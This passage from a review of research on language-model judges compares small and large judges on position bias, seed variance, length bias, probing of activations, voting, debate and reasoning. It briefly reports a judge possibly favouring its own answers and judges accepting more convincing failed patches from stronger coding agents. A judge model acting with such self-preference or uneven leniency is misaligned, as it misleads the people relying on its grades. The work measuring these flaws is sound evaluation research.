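| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 53% |
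| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 51% |

When asked directly, the three smallest models did no better than guessing. Predictions from the activations were far more accurate, and almost equally accurate for every model. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluating an answer takes much less capacity than generating text, and that small models mainly fail at putting their evaluation into words.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. The labels came from another language model, and the test sets contained only 17 to 142 answers. The prompted models ran at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 256 tokens, which may have cut off some replies before the score.

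A bigger problem was that the classifiers did worse when trained on one maths dataset and tested on another. On the simpler task of separating high scores from low ones, Qwen3-1.7B's F1 fell from 72–93% to 24–63%, while always answering "low" would have scored 45%. The drop suggests that the classifiers had mostly learned features specific to one dataset, although the researchers describe the two ranges as comparable.

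### When the information is missing

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for hidden information in a much larger group of judges. Their main comparison covers 50 open models and eight sets of paired answers. The table shows five of those sets, with the verdict averaged over both orders of the answers. The last column is their measure of how well length alone predicts the label, where about 0.5 means that length doesn't predict it at all.

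| Test | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy of probes | Predictable from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6% | 84.6% | 0.80 |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 0.96 |
| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% | 0.62 |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% | 0.52 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 55.5% | 0.49 |

The adversarial part of LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. On these pairs, the verdicts are right less than 50% of the time, while the probes are right 85% of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer would be right 80% of the time, so a probe could do well just by learning to measure length.

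Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes. The probes' accuracy on LLMBar fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations did contain some useful information about these answers, though much less than one would infer from the 85%.

On JudgeBench, where one answer is subtly wrong, the probes did barely better than the judges' own verdicts. The simplest explanation is that most of these judges had no information about which answer was correct. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and an average over 50 judges can hide exceptions. Still, this result makes it seem unlikely that anyone could extract a good verdict from a judge that can't solve the problem.

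Activations may predict better than the verdict margin whether a verdict will survive a swap. Shaik and colleagues used probes to predict reversals from the activations of their four judges on JudgeBench, using only the run in the original order. The AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with the worst results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B and the best for Qwen3-8B. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without further training, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85. The verdict margin did worse, at 0.52 to 0.74, as you would expect if the explanation often settles the choice before the model reaches the verdict letter.

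### What a successful probe proves

If a probe can predict a label, the activations contain information related to that label, but the model may not have worked out the label or used the information. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that counted words and short phrases could also separate AI texts from human ones. The clues were already in the text, and the models' activations preserved them.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can read, activations that affect the verdict when edited, and information that the judge used to reach its verdict. They have evidence for the first two but not the third. When they edited activations in 41 judges, the verdict typically began to change a little over halfway through the layers. But the judges whose verdicts they could change at the earliest layers weren't the ones that gained most from a probe.

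The evidence for a failure of expression is better in somewhat larger models. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whether an answer was correct. They then changed how the models had to reply, for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect or by making "No" mean correct.

When "No" meant correct, the models' verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. A probe fitted on the ordinary question did little better, at 0.64. After the researchers removed the directions in the activations that changed with the instruction, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.78, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary question. Most of the judgment was therefore still in the activations, and the models had failed to translate it into the required word.

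Jang and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction. This moved the verdict as they predicted, while pushing along random directions had essentially no effect. The result is stronger evidence of a link between the probe and the verdict than prediction alone. However, they tested no model below 7 billion parameters, so a 1-billion-parameter judge may have no comparable judgment to recover.

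Researchers can also find unused information without access to a model's activations. Cao and colleagues used reference labels to learn new weights for the attribute comparisons that each judge had already made. This raised accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B from 63.8% to 69.5% without changing the model or its comparisons. Its comparisons had captured useful differences between the answers, but its overall verdict had weighted them wrongly. Some of the gain came from one dataset whose labels were easy to predict from style.

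Users might also be able to detect when a judge is guessing by using a probe. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the chance that a verdict was right. They compared these estimates with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten runs that agreed. The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge.

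| Source of the estimate | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 19 points | 4 points |
| Agreement over ten runs | 19 points | 7 points |
| Probe | 12 points | 15 points |

Agreement between runs predicted accuracy poorly on the harder test, as it would for any judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference. The probe predicted accuracy better there, but its confidence was too low on RewardBench, where the judge was usually right. A small gap between a probe's confidence and the judge's accuracy wouldn't prove that the probe can identify guesses. A probe that assigned the judge's average accuracy to every verdict would have no gap, but it couldn't distinguish a guess from a well-founded verdict.

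## How do large judges fail differently?

The experiments so far give little support to the common assumption that small judges are noisy and large ones are biased. Size was a poor predictor of stability in *JudgeSense* and *Safer or Luckier?*, and some of the smallest judges had the strongest bias toward answers in one position.

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks (MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench) and about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature 0. It provides limited evidence about model size, because only one judge, Qwen 3 8B, is known to be small, and several companies don't publish the size of their models. The table shows some of the JudgeBench results. Test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs, where 1 means perfect agreement.

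| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy | Test-retest reliability | Swap flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 8 billion | 64.5% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 66.4% | 0.892 | 25.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 120 billion | 85.4% | 0.920 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | unpublished | 67.6% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | unpublished | 81.2% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | unpublished | 95.6% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
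| Gemini 3.1 Pro | unpublished | 96.4% | 0.978 | 2.0% |

The small judge repeats its verdicts as reliably as the best judge in the table, but it reverses its preference on more than a third of the pairs when the two answers swap positions. If anything, this is the opposite of the usual contrast between small and large judges. Llama 3.3 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters but is less repeatable and hardly more accurate.

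Raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges. The gap doesn't distinguish small judges from large ones, since it was 40 points for Qwen 3 8B and 41 for GPT-5.4-mini. Ties probably account for much of the gap.

### A paradox that is partly arithmetic

Norman and colleagues highlight two judges in production use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 on MT-Bench and marked position bias. Their bias scores, which compare answer A's share of the verdicts with 50%, were 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini.

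These values are too high to fit the same judges' swap flip rates. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and always names a winner, its bias can't exceed half its swap flip rate. When the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, it picks each slot once, so only pairs where it reverses its preference can contribute to the bias. Qwen reversed its preference on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and Gemini on 12.2%, so their biases can be at most 0.095 and 0.061.

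Ties may explain the discrepancy. If a tie counts as a verdict that didn't go to A, a judge that declares many ties will seem biased even if it favors neither slot. The swap flip rates are safer to use, and by that measure Gemini 2.5 Flash is unremarkable on MT-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its verdict on 12.3% of the pairs, and its reported position bias was only 0.041. Qwen 3 8B still stands out, with the highest swap flip rate of the 17 judges that took the MT-Bench consistency test.

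### Repeated votes from small and large judges

All of those runs used temperature 0, so they can't show how often a new seed would change a verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence, because it samples several votes from the same judge at temperature 0.7. It uses LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that tests whether an answer follows its instructions. The judges were Qwen3 models and MiniMax's much larger M2 models.

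They report the correlation *ρ* between the errors of two votes by the same judge. If *p* is the judge's accuracy over the whole test, the correlation can be converted into run-to-run disagreement:

$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

Qwen3-1.7B was 46.3% accurate, and the correlations between runs for the Qwen3 judges were 0.944 to 0.972, so two runs of the 1.7B model disagreed on only 1.4% to 2.8% of the pairs. The MiniMax judges had correlations of 0.664 to 0.706 and accuracies below 90%, so their runs must have disagreed on at least 5% of the pairs.

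The small judge was at chance on this test (the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 41.6% to 51.1%), yet it gave nearly the same verdicts with every seed. The larger judges were more accurate, but their verdicts changed more from seed to seed. One likely reason is that the MiniMax models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives the runs more chances to diverge. The experiment compares two families of models, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

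The same pattern appears between two commercial judges from Anthropic. Ayyagari reran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Across the reruns, Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's cheapest line, changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

### What happens when the pairs are too hard

A large judge can also do badly when the task is near the limit of its own ability. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to create such tasks. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept those it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers come from the same model, so style gives the judge little help. A judge of similar ability has to spot a mistake it might have made itself.

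In 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to work out its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the first score as no better than random guessing, but a fair coin would score only 25% under their rule that a judge must be right in both orders. A judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference could score about 50% under this rule. That explanation is unlikely for GPT-4o, because Norman and colleagues found that it was right 66.7% of the time with one verdict per pair.

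A better example of a large judge at chance is Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. It scored 26% on the coding pairs, almost exactly what random guessing would score, although there were only 42 pairs. When Tan and colleagues asked it to solve the underlying problems instead, it solved 64%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the judge has to be right twice on each pair, but they show that a model that can write a correct program can't always recognise one.

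Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, it scored 64.3% on the pairs from GPT-4o's answers and 44.8% on the pairs from its own. The drop supports the idea that judges have particular trouble with their own mistakes, but some of it must have another cause, because the new pairs were harder for other judges too.

Newer judges largely pass this test. Their results can be compared with those from 2024 by subtracting half the swap flip rate from the accuracy, which gives the share of pairs on which a judge is right in both orders. GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies, so it can be used to check this method. Norman and colleagues' figures imply a score of 48.6% for it, close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-5.4, 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models date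 from early 2026, and Norman and colleagues had switched off or restricted their built-in reasoning.

Whether a judge is near chance depends on the set of pairs it is tested on. The strongest judges now do well on the set where GPT-4o scored about 50%, but many small judges still do poorly on it.

### Is it size or generation?

The judges that do well on JudgeBench are usually both larger and newer than the ones that do badly. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family and generation removes the difference in age. *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 evaluation, compares Qwen3 judges this way. The 32B judge was nine points more accurate than the 8B judge on RewardBench (86.8% against 77.8%), but they scored almost the same on JudgeBench (61.5% and 61.1%).

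Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern across four sets of human or expert labels.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

After correction for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant improvements were from 1.7B to 4B on the first two tests. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy to 61.7%, most of the way to the 32B model's score. The two apparent declines in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

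A newer generation can matter more. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the training of Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss language model, in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. They needed a judge to score its answers during training, and wanted one that fitted on a single node of their supercomputer to replace Qwen3-235B, which took up four. Each judge scored answers one at a time for helpfulness, so the order of the answers had no effect.

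| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 235 billion | 35 billion | 27 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 22 billion | 3 billion | 27 billion |
| JudgeBench | 77.5% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.1% | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| RM-Bench | 79.3% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 67.9% | 69.2% | 80.9% |

The 27B judge matches or beats a judge almost nine times its size on all three benchmarks. Its biggest lead is on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, which test whether a judge can look past an answer's style.

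This comparison shows that total size is a bad guide to judging ability, but not that a newer model can do the same job with less computation. The two Qwen models with the most parameters are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 27B model, going by its name, uses all of its parameters. It therefore does slightly more computation per token than the 235B model and nine times as much as the 35B model, which did far worse on RewardBench 2 despite also being newer than the 235B model.

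The tie on RewardBench 2 also depends on one of its six categories, which contains questions with several equally good answers. The 27B judge leads there by 87.1% to 76.0%. Over the other five categories, the 235B judge averages 76.1% and the 27B judge 74.4%. Both do poorly on instructions with precise requirements, where the 27B judge picks the best of four answers 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

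*CogEvol* (2026) compares two generations of judges of the same size, 27B, on generated learning pages. Neither was clearly better. With only the quality judges active, Qwen3.8 had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.741, against 0.716 for Qwen3.6. With the full scoring system, Qwen3.6 had the higher correlation, 0.773 to 0.749.

### Which biases remain in strong judges?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in every judge they tested, including GPT-4. The bias has since become much weaker in the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reverse their verdicts on only about 2% of pairs in JudgeBench, compared with just under 4% in MT-Bench, which is easier. A likely explanation is that JudgeBench pairs have a right answer that these judges can find, while many MT-Bench pairs are close to a tie even for people.

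Other large judges are less steady. Yang and colleagues found that the MiniMax models reversed their verdicts on 12% to 15% of the LLMBar pairs, compared with 32% for Qwen3-1.7B. Across the eight judges in their main comparison, accuracy and the swap flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. This is what you would expect if position affects the verdict less when a judge responds more strongly to quality.

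The evidence conflicts on whether length still biases judges. Norman and colleagues report that the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges, and suggest that the problem has faded. But length and quality vary together in ordinary pairs, so padding an answer with text that adds nothing isolates the effect of length better than a correlation does. On Yang and colleagues' measure of how much padding sways a judge, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.55 and the MiniMax models about 0.13, so the effect was smaller in the stronger judges but still present.

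*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested expanded answers and found that the direction of length bias differs between model families. Three of its five judges, Llama among them, favored the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44. Claude favored the shorter one by 0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Averaging over these judges could cancel out the bias in the total while it still affected individual verdicts.

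Judges may also favor their own writing. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-235B to pick the best of 24 models' answers for an earlier stage of training, it picked its own 21.6% of the time, more often than any other model's. Answers from the newer Qwen3.5-397B had a slightly higher average score but were picked 16.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference. The figures don't prove it, though, because the model with the higher average doesn't necessarily produce the best answer most often.

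### Leniency that depends on who is being graded

Large judges can be too strict rather than too lenient. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared candidate judges with legal experts and found that the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed an item more than three times as often as they wrongly passed one. GPT-5.4 was more balanced, with 1.3 wrong failures for each wrong pass.

The direction of the errors can even change with the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 made 13 errors with the basic prompt, 9 of them lenient, and 17 with a longer prompt, only 5 of them lenient. Gemini 3.7 Flash made only lenient errors, whatever the length of the prompt. Both judges were usually right, and these error counts are small.

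A constant tendency to be lenient does limited damage when the goal is to compare two systems, because it raises both scores. It does more damage if it favors one of them. Let *p* be the share of tasks a system really completes. A judge that accepts a share *t* of its successes and a share *f* of its failures will report a success rate of

$$tp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose an old and a new coding agent each complete half their tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes from both. If it accepts 20% of the old agent's failures but 40% of the new agent's, the measured success rate will be 55% for the old agent and 65% for the new one, even though both succeed equally often.

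*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports evidence of this in real coding agents. Judges from several providers graded patches from 35 public versions of an agent on 250 software issues, and the software's own tests determined whether each patch was correct. The more capable the agent, the more of its failed patches the judges accepted. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94.

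The obvious explanation is that better agents make more convincing mistakes. The tests may also have wrongly rejected some of those patches. Li treats the tests as an imperfect standard, and human reviewers haven't yet checked the patches.

In the study, one agent scored nine points higher than another on a set of customer-service tasks, judged by the final state of the database, but one of the four judges ranked it lower. That judge penalised a habit in how the better agent worked, which the official score ignored. Running the judge again would presumably have produced the same mistake.

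Correcting the judge with labels from an earlier version of the agent raised the average error in the coding comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because the judge's error rates had changed between versions.

### What happens when you replace the judge?

The choice of judge matters even among strong models, because no judge was best on every test in Yang and colleagues' experiments. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena with 74.2%. Accuracy on the pairwise tests never changed by more than 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next. Norman and colleagues found even larger shifts in rank, with Llama 3.3 70B placing 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this shift is noise, because the scores on MT-Bench are so close together.

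Ayyagari tested how this affects conclusions about other models by checking 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 held in all ten runs. Only 8 held for every judge that assessed them, a difference that rerunning Gemini alone would not have revealed.

The judges also share some errors. Every judge contradicted the same two of the 15 expected results, although those expectations may have been wrong, and answer length could explain one of the contradictions. Yang and colleagues found that panels of different judges were less accurate than they would have been if their mistakes had been independent.

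Other studies found that changing the judge made little difference:

- *TutorCaseBench* (2026) scores AI tutors on their replies to students who are upset, distracted or refusing to work. Its results stayed consistent when another model replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.
- *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) regraded answers to 615 questions with three cheaper commercial judges and reached the same conclusions about the models.
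- *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tried seven cheaper judges on 14 test cases that it had used to check its flagship judges, and six passed. The one that failed, GPT-5-mini, had a stronger form of an instability already present in GPT-5.

The first two gave the judge a checklist for each question, and the business study added a reference solution. This leaves less room for the judge's own preferences than asking it to pick the better answer. The systems' scores can also be far enough apart that many individual disagreements don't change the ranking. On TutorCaseBench, success rates run from 31.7% to 55.8%, so most of the ranking should hold, but the order of the top two models is less certain because they are only 1.1 points apart.

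### Small and large judges compared

The table sorts the failures by cause. "Averaging" means combining repeated runs of the same judge on the same prompt.

| Failure and cause | Small judges | Large judges | Does a new seed expose it? | Does swapping expose it? | Does averaging remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie: the margin is close to zero | On many close pairs | On harder or evenly matched pairs | Yes, above temperature 0 | Often | It removes the variation but not the error |
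| Slot pull: position outweighs quality | Often strong | Weak in the best, moderate in others | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Blanket acceptance: one label nearly always wins | Common without a reference | Less common | Rarely | Not applicable | No |
| Convincing mistake: the judge can't solve the problem | On ordinary maths | Near the limit of the judge's ability | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Uneven leniency: one system's failures look better | Little evidence | Found in coding agents | Probably not | Not applicable | No |

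The evidence is thinnest for the effect of the seed, because the disagreement rates calculated above from Yang and colleagues' repeated votes cover only two model families on LLMBar, and the MiniMax judges differ from the Qwen3 judges in more than size. Li's study of uneven leniency didn't set out to compare small judges with large ones. A small judge that accepts almost every answer would have little room to be more lenient toward a better system, but one that grades reasonably well could show the same uneven leniency as a large judge.

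## Can reasoning, references, repeated votes or training rescue a small judge?

Small judges have gained most from references, reasoning and training, and very little from repeated votes. Voting removes sampling noise, and showing each pair in both orders removes a bias toward one position, but neither gives the judge new information about the answers. A reference answer, a rubric or a set of worked examples adds that information through the prompt, written reasoning lets the model work some of it out, and training changes the model itself.

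### Repeated votes

Suppose a judge picks the better answer of a pair with probability *p* on each run. If you run it an odd number of times, *n*, and take the majority verdict, that verdict is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| *p* on this pair | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78% | 92% | practically 100% |
| 0.55 | 57% | 63% | 84% |
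| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.30 | 22% | 8% | practically 0% |

Majority voting returns the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. A judge that chooses correctly with probability 0.7 on half the pairs and 0.3 on the other half averages 50% accuracy with either one vote or 101 votes per pair. If the judge outputs its letter without reasoning first, greedy decoding finds its most common answer in a single run.

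Jayarao and colleagues tried voting with each of their three Qwen3 judges, which took three times the computation of a single run. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points for the 0.6B and 4B models and fell by 1 point for the 1.7B model. The average gain across all three sizes and four RewardBench categories was about one point.

Three votes raised the 4B model's accuracy on Reasoning pairs only from 77% to 78%. If the model had a 77% chance of being right on every pair, voting would have raised its accuracy to 87%. Most of its mistakes must therefore recur on nearly every run. The sampling settings contributed to this by stopping the software from drawing unlikely tokens, which left less noise for a vote to remove.

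### Panels and debates

A vote among different models is more likely to help, because their mistakes may differ. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible panels of three from their five most accurate judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone. If its three members had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

The paper explains this with a formula for the variance of a panel's average error:

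$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\big[1 + (K-1)\bar\rho\big]$$

Here *K* is the number of judges, ε is the error rate of each, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with uncorrelated errors have a third of the variance of one judge. If they all make the same errors, ρ̄ is 1 and the variance doesn't fall.

Some of the overlap may come from the suspected errors in the answer key, which voting can't correct. The test also covered only the strongest judges. Weaker judges with more varied errors might gain more from a panel, but you would need labelled examples to choose which ones to combine.

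Debate did worse than voting. In Laddha and colleagues' protocol, three judges first give independent verdicts. If they disagree, each reads the others' arguments, criticises them and revises its verdict, for up to five rounds. If they still disagree after that, the majority verdict is used.

| Debaters | Best member alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 87.0% |
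| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | 83.9% |

Accuracy fell in every configuration. When the copies of Qwen3-4B initially disagreed, a judge with the right verdict abandoned it in 35% to 40% of cases after reading the opposing arguments. The mixed groups lost more accuracy than most of the others, probably because weaker models' arguments led the strongest model to change correct verdicts. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a correct/incorrect label leaves little to discuss, and they don't extend the finding to open-ended judging.

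### Averaging over both orders

Position bias is easier to remove than a shared mistake. With a slot pull of 1.5, a quality effect of only 0.2 and a temperature of 1, the invented judge from earlier gives the better answer a probability of 85% when that answer comes first and 21% when it comes second. Its most likely verdict is "first" both times, so the two verdicts contradict each other and the result is a tie. Averaging the probabilities before choosing cancels the slot pull and leaves the small quality effect, so the better answer wins with an average probability of 53%.

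Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the effect on real judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Llama-3.1-8B could choose either answer or declare a tie, and a tie earned half a point. Taking its most likely verdict for each order of the answers and then combining the two gave 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised the score from 57.5% to 78.1%. The probabilities contained a good deal of information that was missing from the contradictory verdicts, because the judge leaned toward its preferred position more strongly when the better answer was there.

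In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a decision model called Kev-4B gained between 1.8 and 5.5 points on four pairwise tests when it judged each pair in both orders instead of one. Also asking the question in three different wordings, which raised the number of calls from two to six, gave no consistent further gain.

Averaging over both answer orders can't help much if the judge has almost no preference for the better answer. Kev-0.8B, from the same family, changed its verdict on 68% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped. With the two orders averaged, it scored 54.0% on JudgeBench and 48.4% on LLMBar, against a chance score of 50%.

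### Reading the probabilities

Even with one answer and no slots, a sampled verdict throws information away. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) instead calculates the probability of "yes" from all the tokens that could express the verdict:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in \text{no}} q(v)}$$

where *q*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*. An answer with a "yes" probability of 0.95 then ranks above one with 0.55, although greedy decoding would say "yes" to both.

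For numerical scores, the equivalent is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Two answers may both have 7 as their most likely score, while the second most likely is 8 for one and 6 for the other. Their averages differ, which breaks the tie.

Wang and colleagues found that such averages beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%. Its most likely scores had tied on 35% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. Averaging gave the better answer the higher score in 69% of those pairs, which added 6.7 points, nearly all of the 7.1-point gain.

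When a judge chooses between two letters and sees the answers in a single order, reading the probabilities doesn't change the winner. It only shows how narrow the win was and lets you average over orders.

Score probabilities can also carry a bias of their own, because models favor some numbers whatever the text says. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to measure this preference directly by asking judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters for random numbers. They compared each number's probability with an even spread, then adjusted the logits used for judging:

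$$\text{new logit}(y) = \text{logit}(y) + \lambda\,\big[\log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)\big]$$

*U* is the even spread, *P*<sub>random</sub> is what the model produced, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers tuned λ on labelled examples.

The correction had very uneven effects when a description of the judging task came before the request for a random number. When Llama-3.1-8B rated how similar two sentences were, its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while Qwen2.5-14B's stayed at 0.82. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the average correlation across five judges rose only from 0.13 to 0.14, so preferences for particular numbers were evidently not the main obstacle on that task.

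### Does written reasoning help?

Jayarao and colleagues' results on Chat Hard show that the remedies' effects vary with model size. The last column shows how much computation each remedy uses with the 4B model, relative to a plain prompt.

| Set-up | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Cost at 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.5% | 46.6% | 60.1% | 1 |
| Combined runs | 46.1% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 3.0 |
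| Seven worked examples | 48.4% | 52.1% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Rubric | 44.7% | 49.7% | 68.9% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 45.8% | 49.6% | 70.3% | 1.5 |
| Thinking mode | 46.6% | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 |

Thinking mode gave the 1.7B model the same accuracy as the 4B model had without it. It barely changed the 0.6B model's accuracy here, but raised it from 51.5% to 70.3% on the Reasoning category, so even a very small judge can use reasoning on some tasks. On Safety, thinking mode didn't change the accuracy of either smaller model.

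Reasoning also reduced bias. When the two answers were swapped, the 4B model kept its preference on 91% of pairs with thinking mode on and 83% with it off. When the researchers padded the worse answer with extra text, the model kept 83% of its verdicts with thinking mode on and 74% with it off.

A newer model of the same size improved even more. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Qwen3.5-4B scored 62.9% on JudgeBench with one call per pair and no thinking. With up to 4,000 tokens of thinking, it scored 84.0%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without reasoning, even though the software had to cut it off and force a verdict on 63% of the pairs.

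Thinking is slow. It took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, while Kev-4B answered its questions about a pair in 0.7 seconds. The cost column in the table doesn't show this difference because it counts arithmetic operations. A model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time, so 1.9 times the arithmetic can take much more than 1.9 times as long.

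### When reasoning makes a judge worse

Even when a judge is given the correct answer, reasoning can make its verdicts less accurate. Laddha and colleagues compared ten-token verdicts with long reasoning in 13 judges that could do both. On maths, the quick verdicts were more accurate for eight of them. Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM-Plus fell from 96.0% to 85.5% with reasoning. Its new errors were mostly on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer. The model followed the student's steps and accepted the final answer, when it only needed to compare that answer with the correct one.

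On general questions, however, reasoning was better for eight of the 13. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test in which students work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Laddha and colleagues think that judging these answers requires step-by-step reasoning. But the judge had the correct option in its prompt, so the extra tokens may just have given it room to find the student's choice and compare the two.

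Wang and colleagues found that short explanations often lower accuracy too. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to explain itself before scoring an answer reduced its RewardBench accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%, using averaged scores in both cases. But when it had to choose directly between two answers, an explanation raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. These results are compatible with the gains from thinking mode, because Llama-3.1-8B wrote only a brief justification, whereas Qwen3 was trained in long reasoning and could use far more tokens.

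Reasoning also makes the verdict probabilities much less useful, because the reasoning text has usually determined the verdict before the judge states it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge that wrote its reasoning first gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 replies. Measuring such a judge's uncertainty requires sampling several separate explanations and checking how often they lead to the same verdict. Repeated runs are more useful for this than for trying to raise accuracy.

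### Rubrics and worked examples

On the Safety part of RewardBench, a rubric helped more than reasoning. It raised Qwen3-1.7B from 71.6% to 84.5% and Qwen3-4B from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking mode raised the 4B model only to 87.7%. The rubrics defined a correct refusal, listed mistakes such as hedging, and told the judge to penalise refusals of harmless requests. Writing the safety policy down helps because a model can't deduce it by reasoning longer about two replies. However, Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, and a rubric written for a test may work less well on other data.

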